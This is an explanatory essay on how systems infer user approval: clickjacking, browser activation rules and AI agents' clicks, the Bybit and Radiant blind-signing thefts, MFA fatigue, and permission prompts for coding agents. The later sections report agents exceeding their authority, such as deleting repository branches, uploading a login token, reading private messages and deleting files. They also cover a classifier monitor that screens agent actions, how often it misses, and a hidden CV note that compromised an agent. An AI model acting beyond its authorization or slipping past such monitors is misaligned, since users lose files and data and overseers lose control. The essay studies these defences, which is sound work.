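Jesse Ruderman reported the double-click problem in 2002, when a site could open a browser's installation prompt just as a user was about to click. In December 2024, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo showed that the attack, which he called DoubleClickjacking, still worked against the approval pages of major sites that block framing. He suggested that sites keep sensitive buttons inactive until they detect a mouse movement or a key press, which is similar to the pointer-entry rule that stopped all 88 attempts in 2012.

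In August 2025, Marek Tóth presented a clickjacking attack on password managers' browser extensions. These extensions often insert a small menu into the web page when they offer to fill in a login. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates security warnings, explains in its notice *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* that code in the page can make this menu invisible but still clickable. Someone who thinks they are dismissing a cookie banner may then give the page their details. According to The Hacker News (2025), Tóth found that one click could expose credit card details, personal data or logins, including one-time codes. Framing rules don't prevent this, because the menu is part of the page itself.

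All 11 password managers that Tóth tested were vulnerable at first, and five of their makers had released fixes by the time he published. 1Password (2025) listed passkeys among the affected items and said there was "no comprehensive technical fix", so it focused on an alert that asks before filling, which amounts to a second click. CERT/CC agreed that no one group, whether websites, password managers or users, could eliminate the problem alone. The USC Office of Cybersecurity's *Clickjacking password manager exploit* (2025) noted on 27 August that nobody had reported a real attack.

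Phones have the same weakness. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that an Android app with no permissions could use the animation between two apps to hide the second one. The user keeps seeing the first app, but their taps go to the second (TU Wien Informatics). A malicious game could use this to trick a player into granting access to sensitive data or even wiping the phone. All 20 participants in a user study missed at least one variant of the attack. About three-quarters of the nearly 100,000 Play Store apps the team analysed had at least one screen that an attacker could target.

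Beer and colleagues report that the browser makers fixed their part of this in Chrome 135 and Firefox 136. Android itself took longer, and Red Hot Cyber reported in July 2025 that the attack still worked on Android 15 and 16. Android had protections against one app drawing over another, but TapTrap avoids them by opening the target app in front and making it transparent.

### Browsers treat a recent click as a sign of intent

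Browsers constantly make the same inference as websites. The "user activation" rule in the HTML standard lets a web page open a pop-up window or a sharing menu only after the user has interacted with the page.

For each window, the browser stores the time of the last qualifying interaction, t<sub>0</sub>. At time t, the window has "transient" activation if

t<sub>0</sub> ≤ t < t<sub>0</sub> + d

where d is a duration chosen by the browser, usually a few seconds. Some features, including pop-ups, use up the activation, so a page can't open ten windows after one click. There is also a "sticky" form, which lasts as long as the page is open. In August 2025, the developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, announced in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) that they would preserve it when the user moves to another page on the same site.

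The browser records when the user clicked, but not which button they pressed or why. So when someone clicks "play" on a video, the page can also open a window during the next few seconds. The rule can also block an action the user did want. In an example from WebKit's *The User Activation API*, by the team behind Safari's browser engine, someone clicks to share a picture, but the file takes so long to download that the activation expires and the sharing fails.

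This crude test works fairly well for pop-ups because a mistake only opens one unwanted window, but it would be a poor way to authorize a payment.

### When an agent clicks

To qualify, an interaction must be "trusted". Nguyen (2023) quotes the rule in a WebKit bug report, and it covers mouse presses and most keys if the event's isTrusted attribute is true. The attribute means that the event came through the browser and not from a script in the page, but it doesn't mean that a person was involved.

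How the browser treats an agent's click therefore depends on how the agent makes it. If the agent is a script that simulates a click inside the page, the event is untrusted and gives no activation. If the agent uses the browser's automation interface or moves the computer's own mouse pointer, the event is trusted and counts the same as a human click. Browser makers rely on this in WPT, their shared test suite, where *Test for click activation trigger* loads an automation driver so that software can supply the click.

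Automated clicks can go through a check that human clicks don't. According to TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, the WebDriver standard for automating browsers requires software to confirm that nothing covers the target before clicking it. This protects an agent against some hidden buttons, but only if the agent selects buttons through the page's code. An agent that clicks on coordinates in a screenshot can fail to notice a transparent button, just as a person can.

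Agents have their own weaknesses. At a W3C session in November 2025, one participant argued that people differ in their biases and defenses, while copies of one agent are uniform (W3C, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, 2025). The fake cursor fooled 43% of people in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but a trick that fools one copy of an agent might fool nearly all of them.

Another participant observed that when a site asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes". The site would then have a trusted click on a fully visible button after a suitable delay, even though the user might be asleep. A camera button drawn by the system would have the same problem, since it relies on a genuine user action.

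One remedy is for browsers to stop counting agents' clicks, but agents would then fail at ordinary errands, such as opening a window that the user asked for. The remedy could also block software that clicks for people with disabilities, whose clicks express what they want as well as anyone else's do. A browser can identify the clicks made by its own built-in agent, but in June 2026 a member of the W3C group designing a way for websites to work with agents pointed out that browsers can't always detect that an agent is in control.

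### Proposals in 2026

That group's project is WebMCP, which lets a website offer agents a list of functions to call, such as "add to cart". Google began public trials in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). An agent that calls a function can't click the wrong button, but the function can do something other than what its name suggests. Hidde, in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes the WebKit team's objection that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior", a limitation acknowledged in the specification itself. As with clickjacking, an action can be misrepresented, here by a description instead of a picture. The WebKit team would prefer sites to describe their ordinary buttons better, which would also help people who use screen readers.

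WebMCP also needs a way to bring the user back for important steps. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group is considering a requestUserInput function with three modes. In "interactive" mode, the website collects the answer on its own page. In "form" mode, the agent's software displays a form and passes the answer back. In "url" mode, the user responds at a separate web address. The group agreed in June to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the others.

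That order looks unfortunate for proving what a user wants, because an agent that can click on the website's page could presumably answer the question itself. The url mode is more promising if the address opens somewhere the agent can't access, such as the user's phone. One member of the group saw value in having the user go "outside of the space where agent is operating". That extra step would be worth the trouble for £4,800, though it wouldn't be necessary for choosing a delivery slot.

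Chrome's own advice to websites is stricter. Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* recommends action binding and a short expiry time for important approvals. The website still has to find out who gave the approval.

W3C's draft on user agents describes an agent's duties to its user. It counts AI systems that act on websites for someone as user agents, as well as browsers, and requires them to communicate clearly what they do automatically and what the consequences are. If a page requests several permissions at once, the draft requires that a user activation started the request and that the user can see all the permissions and grant only some. Under the current HTML rule, an agent's own click could count as that activation. At the November session, one participant proposed treating the agent and the browser as separate parties so that the browser could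 enforce rules on the agent. That separation would make the draft easier to apply, because the browser could then require the activation to come from the user. The draft is a work in progress that W3C has not endorsed, so browser makers have no obligation to follow it.

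## The Bybit theft: approving a transaction nobody could read

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. They got authorized people to approve the transaction, without stealing a signing key or finding a flaw in the cryptography. Each approver used a hardware wallet, a small device that stores a private key and signs with it, so the key never reaches a computer.

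Most of the money was ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Bybit stored it in a cold wallet and regularly moved some to a hot wallet, which stays online. The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. It came from Safe, a widely used provider of multi-signature wallets, which carry out a transaction only after several people sign it with their own keys. Bybit required three signatures.

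The signers reviewed transactions on Safe's website. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the site in a way that affected only Bybit. Bybit said two outside security firms had found no sign of a break-in to its systems. The FBI blamed the theft on hackers working for North Korea.

### What each screen displayed

The signers meant to make a routine transfer of ether to another Bybit wallet, and Safe's website displayed that transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to *ByBit Hack Incident Analysis*, a blog post that summarizes the livestream he gave two hours after the theft, he said the page showed the correct address and came from Safe's real site.

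It is less clear what the hardware wallets displayed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, recreated the request on common wallets. Some models list the fields of the message one by one, while others can't interpret it and ask the user to sign anyway. Zhou said he hadn't checked the transaction data on his device. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers in general had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices.

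The devices signed a different instruction from the one shown on the website. When the blockchain executed the signed instruction, the cold wallet made a delegate call to the attackers' contract, meaning that it ran that contract's code with access to the wallet's own stored records. The code overwrote the record of where the wallet's rules are kept. The wallet then followed rules set by the attackers, who withdrew 401,347 ether and other tokens.

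The blockchain executed exactly what the devices signed, and the signatures came from the right people's keys, but the website showed something different from what was signed. Stronger identity checks would not have fixed that. *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) makes the same point about passkeys. It was published by Ledger, a hardware wallet maker that sells a rival to Safe's product.

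A very attentive signer with a good device could have noticed a different destination address and a field named "operation" containing 1 instead of 0. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a legitimate transfer by delegate call on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the 1 could have taken it for normal practice. The attackers had also given their function the same name as the standard function for sending tokens, so a program that decoded the call by its name would have reported a transfer of zero tokens.

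### A payment in hexadecimal

Signing data that the signer can't read or interpret is known as blind signing. Suppose the plumber accepts a digital token worth one pound, and the user's agent prepares a payment of 480 tokens. The instruction to the token's contract might look like this:

```
a9059cbb
0000000000000000000000005f3a91c07be24d68a1390cf57d82b64e1a7c03d9
000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000001c9c3800
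```

The first line identifies the standard "transfer" function, and the second is the plumber's account. The third is the amount in millionths of a token, written in base 16, so 1c9c3800 means 480,000,000, or 480 tokens. If the agent enters 4,800 tokens by mistake, the line ends in 11e1a3000. Few people could tell by looking that this number is ten times the other.

The readable version is "Send 480 tokens to the plumber". Most wallets can display this for a simple transfer, but for anything more complicated they need information about what the contract's functions and numbers mean. A hardware wallet without that information may show only a hash, which is even less informative than the hexadecimal.

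Ordinary users also lose money to blind signing. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, cites an estimate that phishing sites that empty crypto wallets took about $84 million from 106,000 victims in 2025. In a common version, the site asks for a signature that appears to be for logging in but actually gives permission to withdraw the victim's tokens.

### Why three signers didn't help

Multi-signature approval protects well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because one signature isn't enough. It can also catch mistakes if the signers check independently. Suppose each of three signers misses a wrong detail one time in five, roughly the failure rate for obvious changes in the online banking experiment. All three will then miss it only one time in 125.

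That calculation doesn't apply when everyone relies on the same false page. Each of Bybit's signers could have read the website carefully and correctly concluded that it showed the right transfer. More signers checking the same page would have reached the same conclusion.

In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends a check on a separate, secure computer. A script there calculates the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. The signer has to get the transaction details for the script from a trustworthy source because, as the wallet developer Candide warns, someone who copies them from the compromised page may just confirm the attacker's version. Trail of Bits admits in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that checks across several devices take minutes per transaction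 and are unrealistic for most users.

Software could have caught the mismatch more easily. After each signature, the altered website restored the original transfer, so Safe's servers received a signature that didn't match the transaction and evidently accepted both. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's servers now reject such mismatches.

They also suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract with no delegate calls, or a service that checked transactions against preset policies. A rule that the cold wallet may only send ether to Bybit's own hot wallet would have blocked the theft regardless of what the signers saw. The contract itself would have to enforce the rule, or the checking service would have to hold one of the required keys, because Safe's contract lets anyone submit a transaction that has enough signatures, and the thieves submitted this one themselves.

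Radiant Capital, a decentralized finance project, had lost about $50 million in a similar way on 16 October 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers*, the attackers infected three developers' devices with malware. In this attack, Safe's website worked normally, but the malware swapped the transaction on its way to the hardware wallets.

| | Bybit | Radiant Capital |
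|---|---|---|
| What the signers meant | A transfer of ether to another Bybit wallet | A routine adjustment to token payouts |
| What the computers displayed | That transfer | That adjustment |
| What the hardware wallets displayed | Technical fields or unreadable data, depending on the model | Data the device couldn't interpret |
| What the wallets signed | A delegate call to the attackers' contract | A transfer of ownership to the attackers |
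| What the blockchain executed | What the wallets signed | What the wallets signed |

Needing three signatures made the Radiant attack harder, since the attackers had to infect three people's devices instead of one website. But Halborn's *The Radiant Capital Hack* points out that any three of eleven people could sign, which gave the attackers more targets. Safe afterwards advised using signing devices from different manufacturers, according to ChainCatcher's *Safe responds to the blind signature security incident and recommends multi-device signing*. That protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's product, but it adds little if none of the devices can display the transaction readably.

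### Making transactions readable

Ethereum developers had been trying to end blind signing for years. EIP-712, a standard for typed structured data, lets an application send the wallet labelled fields, such as a recipient and a deadline, instead of a string of bytes. The user relies on the wallet to display those fields accurately but doesn't have to believe the website.

Safe already used EIP-712, so Bybit's signers approved a message in this format. The format's main limitation is that it can't explain an instruction nested inside a field. Safe's form has a field named "data" that contains the instruction for another contract, and that instruction stays in hexadecimal. A form can also be too long. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, includes a picture of a hardware wallet prompting its user to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction,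 with more to follow.

A newer standard, *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), lets an application's developers supply the missing explanation in a file that describes what each function does and how wallets should display its numbers. For the plumber's payment, the file would contain the template "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet checks that the file applies to this contract, fills in the blanks and displays the sentence.

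The user now has to trust whoever wrote the description and whoever supplied the token and account names. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth", an account name that suggests Ethereum's co-founder. The screen could read "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", and a hurried user might stop at the first recipient. A public registry stores the descriptions. Independent reviewers can sign statements that a description is accurate, and which reviewers are accepted depends on the wallet.

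Ledger began this work and initially ran the registry. It handed control to the Ethereum Foundation in early 2026, which made the standard easier for competing wallet makers to adopt. The Foundation launched it on 12 May, and *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) lists Trezor and MetaMask among the contributors. According to Four Pillars, the registry had 346 descriptions from 44 projects, including Safe, on 7 May. These descriptions covered only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Trezor planned full support by mid-year, but the timing for software wallets was uncertain. ERC-7730 was still formally a draft in November.

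Wallet makers also have to decide what to do when a transaction has no description. If they block it, the registry could become what *ERC-8283*, a proposal for an alternative registry, calls a "bottlenecked whitelist" of approved contracts. If they allow it, users will keep seeing hexadecimal and may get used to approving it.

Four Pillars thinks clear signing could have blocked the Bybit attack if the signers had read, on the hardware wallet's own screen, that the transaction would replace the contract's logic. It is right about the screen, but the signers probably wouldn't have seen that wording. The attackers were unlikely to register an honest description of their own contract, and a description of Safe's contract could probably have said only that the wallet was about to run code from an unfamiliar address. That should have alarmed anyone expecting a simple transfer, although Bybit's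 signers had approved a delegate call only the month before.

Transaction simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would happen, so it doesn't need a written description. The user has to trust the simulation program, the computer that supplies the transaction, and usually a company that supplies the blockchain data. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes checking that data with cryptographic proofs. Those proofs wouldn't have helped Radiant, because its infected machines displayed harmless data while the wallets signed something else. Radiant's team simulated its transactions and saw nothing wrong, according to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*.

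A simulation can also be out of date, because an attacker may change a contract's state between the simulation and the real transaction. And even with correct data, a tool that reports only balance changes would have missed the Bybit attack. The transaction the signers approved changed the wallet's rules without moving any money, and the withdrawals came afterwards.

### Descriptions that have to be true

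*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* goes further, making a transaction fail if its description is false. The application's contract includes a function D that turns any instruction m into a sentence. The website proposes a sentence d, the wallet displays it, and the user signs m and d together. The contract then works out the correct sentence, D(m), and carries out the instruction only if

Verify(public key, m ‖ D(m), signature) = true

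If the website proposes a false description, the signature covers d instead of D(m), so the check fails. The user still has to trust the wallet and the contract, but not the website. An agent could propose the description just as safely, because only the correct one would pass the check.

Each application would have to write its own function and pay for the extra computation. Users might have to sign twice, once for the application and once for Ethereum. The method also doesn't protect users from a contract with dishonest developers, who could write a misleading D.

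In the forum discussion, one developer objected that an accurate description of a complex transaction would resemble terms of service, which people accept without reading, but later called this argument weaker than it had first seemed. Another participant suggested that users sign limits instead, using a format called ERC-8001. For example, a user could agree to deposit one token and forbid any other approvals or calls, and a verifier would check that the transaction stayed within those limits. A critic replied that the verifier would also have to interpret every other contract the transaction touched, and might have to label many of them "unknown".

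| Remedy | What the user sees | What the user relies on, besides the wallet | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIP-712 | Labelled fields, some in hexadecimal | Their own ability to interpret the fields | In use, though not every hardware wallet can display it |
| ERC-7730 | A plain description | Its authors and reviewers, and the sources of names | Launched in May with limited coverage |
| Simulation | A predicted result | The source of the transaction, the blockchain data, and nothing changing before execution | In use |
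| Enforceable descriptions | A sentence that the contract checks | The contract's developers | A proposal that each application would have to build |

### Did readable text bring understanding?

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) tested whether explanations improve people's decisions. They first surveyed 50 wallet users, most of them experienced. 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but 64% mainly trusted familiar wallets or brands, and only 32% relied on contract data. In a second study, 30 people looked at eight simulated requests. Forty percent would have signed one that gave a contract unlimited permission to spend their tokens, almost as many as the 43% who would have signed a limited version.

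The researchers then built a prototype that adds a panel to the wallet's usual screen. The panel contains a plain-language summary, the important details, and a green, yellow or red risk label. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned experienced users to the usual screen or the prototype and asked each to sign or reject six simulated requests.

| Request | Risk, as rated by experts | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the prototype |
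|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Overall, people using the prototype judged 84.2% of requests correctly, against 67.9% for the others. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 in each group, but the percentages in the table only fit groups of 52 and 51, and one of their statistical tests gives a total of 103. Even with groups that small, the result for unlimited spending is convincing. The phishing result is less so, since a gap that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the prototype had no effect.

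The prototype clearly changed what people did, but it's harder to tell whether they understood more. The risk labels nearly gave away the answers, so someone could do well by signing on green and refusing on red without reading anything. Qin and Duan list 48 participants who mentioned the labels in their comments and only 12 who mentioned what the summaries explained, which suggests that the labels mattered a lot. Willingness to sign the token swap also fell sharply, and some participants complained that they couldn't tell why a request had a medium rating.

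Participants with the prototype did rate the requests as clearer, and several said they learned from the summaries what would happen after signing. One participant, however, worried about relying on the prototype at all: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation". Feeling that a request is clear is also weak evidence of understanding it, because people can feel sure of something they have misread. A better test would ask participants to explain what each request does and compare the full panel with versions showing only the text or only the label.

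The experiment used pretend wallets with no money at stake, and participants mostly had to judge whether a request looked dangerous. Bybit's signers, by contrast, had a particular transfer in mind, as the plumber's customer has a particular invoice. A one-off payment of £4,800 to a genuine plumber isn't dangerous by the experts' definition, so a panel like this one might well give it a green label.

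## Permission prompts: approval at high volume

Bybit's signers had one large transfer to consider, but people who work with coding agents may answer dozens of permission requests a day. The fortieth "yes" is probably weaker evidence of what they want than the first. Companies had already met this problem on a smaller scale with phone prompts asking people to confirm a sign-in.

### Sign-in prompts

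After an employee enters a password, the company's login service sends a signal to an app on the employee's phone. The app shows a notification, and the employee accepts it. An attacker who has the password can trigger the same notification. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who send hundreds of prompts in a short time, until the user presses "accept" by accident or just to make them stop. (MFA means multi-factor authentication.)

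Users should never accept a prompt for a sign-in they didn't start, so the rate at which they do is an error rate. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, put it at about 1% of users on the first try, based on Microsoft's studies. At that rate, an attacker who had 2,000 employees' passwords and sent them one prompt each could expect about 20 to accept. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024, of which users accepted 5%. Most of the people who accepted had received only one to five prompts, so attackers usually didn't need to wear them down with repeated requests.

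Weinert's figure is for "simple" approvals, which users can give without knowing anything about the session they are approving. Number matching makes that harder by requiring the user to type a number from the sign-in page into the phone app. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023) explains that each sign-in has its own number, so a user who can't see the attacker's screen can't accept the request, and sending more prompts doesn't help. Microsoft has made number matching standard for Authenticator notifications, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. An attacker can still get in by giving the user the number and persuading them to type it.

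A matched number is good evidence that the user knew about that sign-in, but it isn't evidence that they approved later actions. For example, the plumber's customer might sign in to the bank this way at nine o'clock, before there is any payment to approve, and an agent might use the open session to pay £4,800 half an hour later.

### How often people approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent's requests mostly come from work the user asked for, so approving them is usually right. That makes approval rates harder to interpret than those for sign-in attacks.

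Users of Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed for approval.

Many users turn off the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although the most common reasons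 for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also can't undo something the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

Other users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so, and many of their rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for instance, lets the agent run any Python program it writes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users of Codex, its coding agent, had the same rule. *Agent Sandboxing*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, also reports that users' rules gave agents more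 permission than desired.

Approval fails partly because some prompts don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups. A routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, so approving it is much like blind-signing a cryptocurrency transaction.

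Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved without close review, against 43% of the others. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

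### A model that screens the agent's actions

Anthropic added a screening model because it thought people stop paying attention when they constantly have to click "approve", and because people who switched off permission checks to avoid the prompts had no protection. Its log of internal incidents included an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

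In the resulting "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit the user's project freely. A separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders it.

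Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might treat that as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users are better placed to judge consent because they know what they meant, but only if they read the permission prompt.

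OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews actions that an agent proposes to take outside its sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without asking. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, which left three for the user.

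### Do people notice the wrong request?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

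The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. A person reviewing only what the classifier had passed would therefore have added very little, at least if they were no more attentive than the testers.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been protecting their own files. Even so, a developer would have to catch several times as many commands like these as the testers did to match the classifier.

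Reading a permission prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. Even a careful user could approve the request, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless.

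Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each one 12 requests and one of four approval screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
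| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information, the last step, may also have helped, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Rearranging made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen. The better screens also took about twice as long to use, which matters to someone who has to answer a hundred of them. Half the requests in the study were bad, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert that developers, who may go weeks without a bad request, don't have.

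In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve each action separately approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

That figure overstates the failures, because people may welcome help they didn't ask for. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Leaving it out lowers the rate to about 32%. The other six are harder to excuse, since they included reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan also asked participants beforehand what they would want. In another group, participants later saw prompts for 56 actions they had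 said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV distorted the agent's ranking of the candidates. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something odd. A reminder beside every answer raised that to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. Participants were using the agents' results, not approving their actions, but the study suggests that even a well-timed interruption leaves most people unaware of a problem.

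Before agents existed, researchers studying security warnings had already described habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so habituation isn't equally severe for all warnings. But those warnings appeared occasionally, while an agent's prompts can arrive every few minutes.

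### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users may approve 97% of requests because they have stopped reading, or because 97% of requests are fine. The approval rate can't distinguish the two. Let b be the share of requests that a user would refuse after reading them carefully, and c the share of those bad requests that the user actually catches. If users never refuse a good request, then

share refused = b × c

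Users refuse 3% of requests if 3% are bad and they catch all of them, or if 22% are bad and they catch 13.6% of those, as in Anthropic's experiment.

The second case is unlikely, because OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved about 99% of the requests it received. The reviewer also misses some problems, but most requests are probably fine. Anthropic's argument that such a high approval rate suggests reflexive clicking is therefore weak by itself. Its comparison with plans is also weak, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

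Both explanations can be true. People may stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 50 a day. A dangerous prompt then arrives about every 20 working days. At the testers' catch rate, the developer would approve six out of seven dangerous prompts, and their overall approval rate would still look reasonable.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people over time, across 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical size of a change stayed the same, and approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects. The rise was also linked to reviewers' experience rather than the date, so improvements in the agents are a less likely explanation. The reviewers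 may still have learned which changes they could safely skim. Ruling that out would require checking whether more bad changes got through.

The most useful data on permission prompts would come from harmless test requests that researchers insert at random into people's ordinary work, with their prior agreement. The tests would have to be rare so that people didn't start looking for them. A 97% approval rate would be no cause for concern if users still caught nearly all the tests after thousands of approvals. If they caught fewer as the prompts added up, the approvals would be weak evidence that anyone had read them. Researchers could also show users a random sample of their past approvals, without time pressure, and ask which they would now refuse. Response times would be less useful because an experienced developer can read a familiar command in a second.

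*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If software that learns from its users turned 20 approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule, it would give the agent permission that the user never meant to grant.

### Fewer prompts, whole plans and undo

Sandboxes are the most convincing way to reduce prompts, because they limit what can go wrong without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic's sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The same paper warns that "always allow" rules also reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise in which users can approve a type of action for the current session only. None of these measures helps much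 with payments, which have to take effect outside the sandbox.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions about those that remain. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. The other group approved 40.3%, though the two rates aren't quite comparable, because the rule-setting group saw only the prompts their own rules produced. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful.

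Approving a whole plan gives the user something worth reading and a chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent does any work. This suits the problems developers report most often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. But the user approves the plan before the agent has settled the details. Approving "Pay the plumber's invoice" won't catch an extra zero that the agent later adds to the payment. A system that relies on plan approval still has to check each later action against the plan.

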